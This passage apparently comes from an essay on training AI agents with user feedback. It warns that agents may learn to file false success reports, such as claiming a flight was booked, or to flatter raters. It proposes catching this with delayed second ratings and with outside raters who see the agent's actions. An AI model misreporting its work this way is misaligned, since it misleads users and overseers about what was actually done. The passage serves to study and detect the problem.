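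People using a feed have mostly seen what they are responding to, such as a video they watched. An agent carries out a task over many steps, and its user may see only its report of what it did. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result. That is plausible for code that people run straight away. But if an agent falsely reports that it has booked a flight, the user may approve the result today and find out only at the airport, long after a five-hour training cycle has rewarded the false report.

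A company could check for this by asking users to rate the same task twice, once when the agent reports back and again after they have seen the outcome. If 80 percent of users are satisfied at the second rating, reliably detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between two versions of the agent would take about 6,400 second ratings per version. If the new version scored higher on the first rating but lower on the second, training would have improved the agent's reports more than its work.

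The company could also have other people rate some of the conversations, as the critic suggests. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about an outside rater, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person. A confident report can still fool outside raters, so they would need to see the agent's actions as well as its messages.
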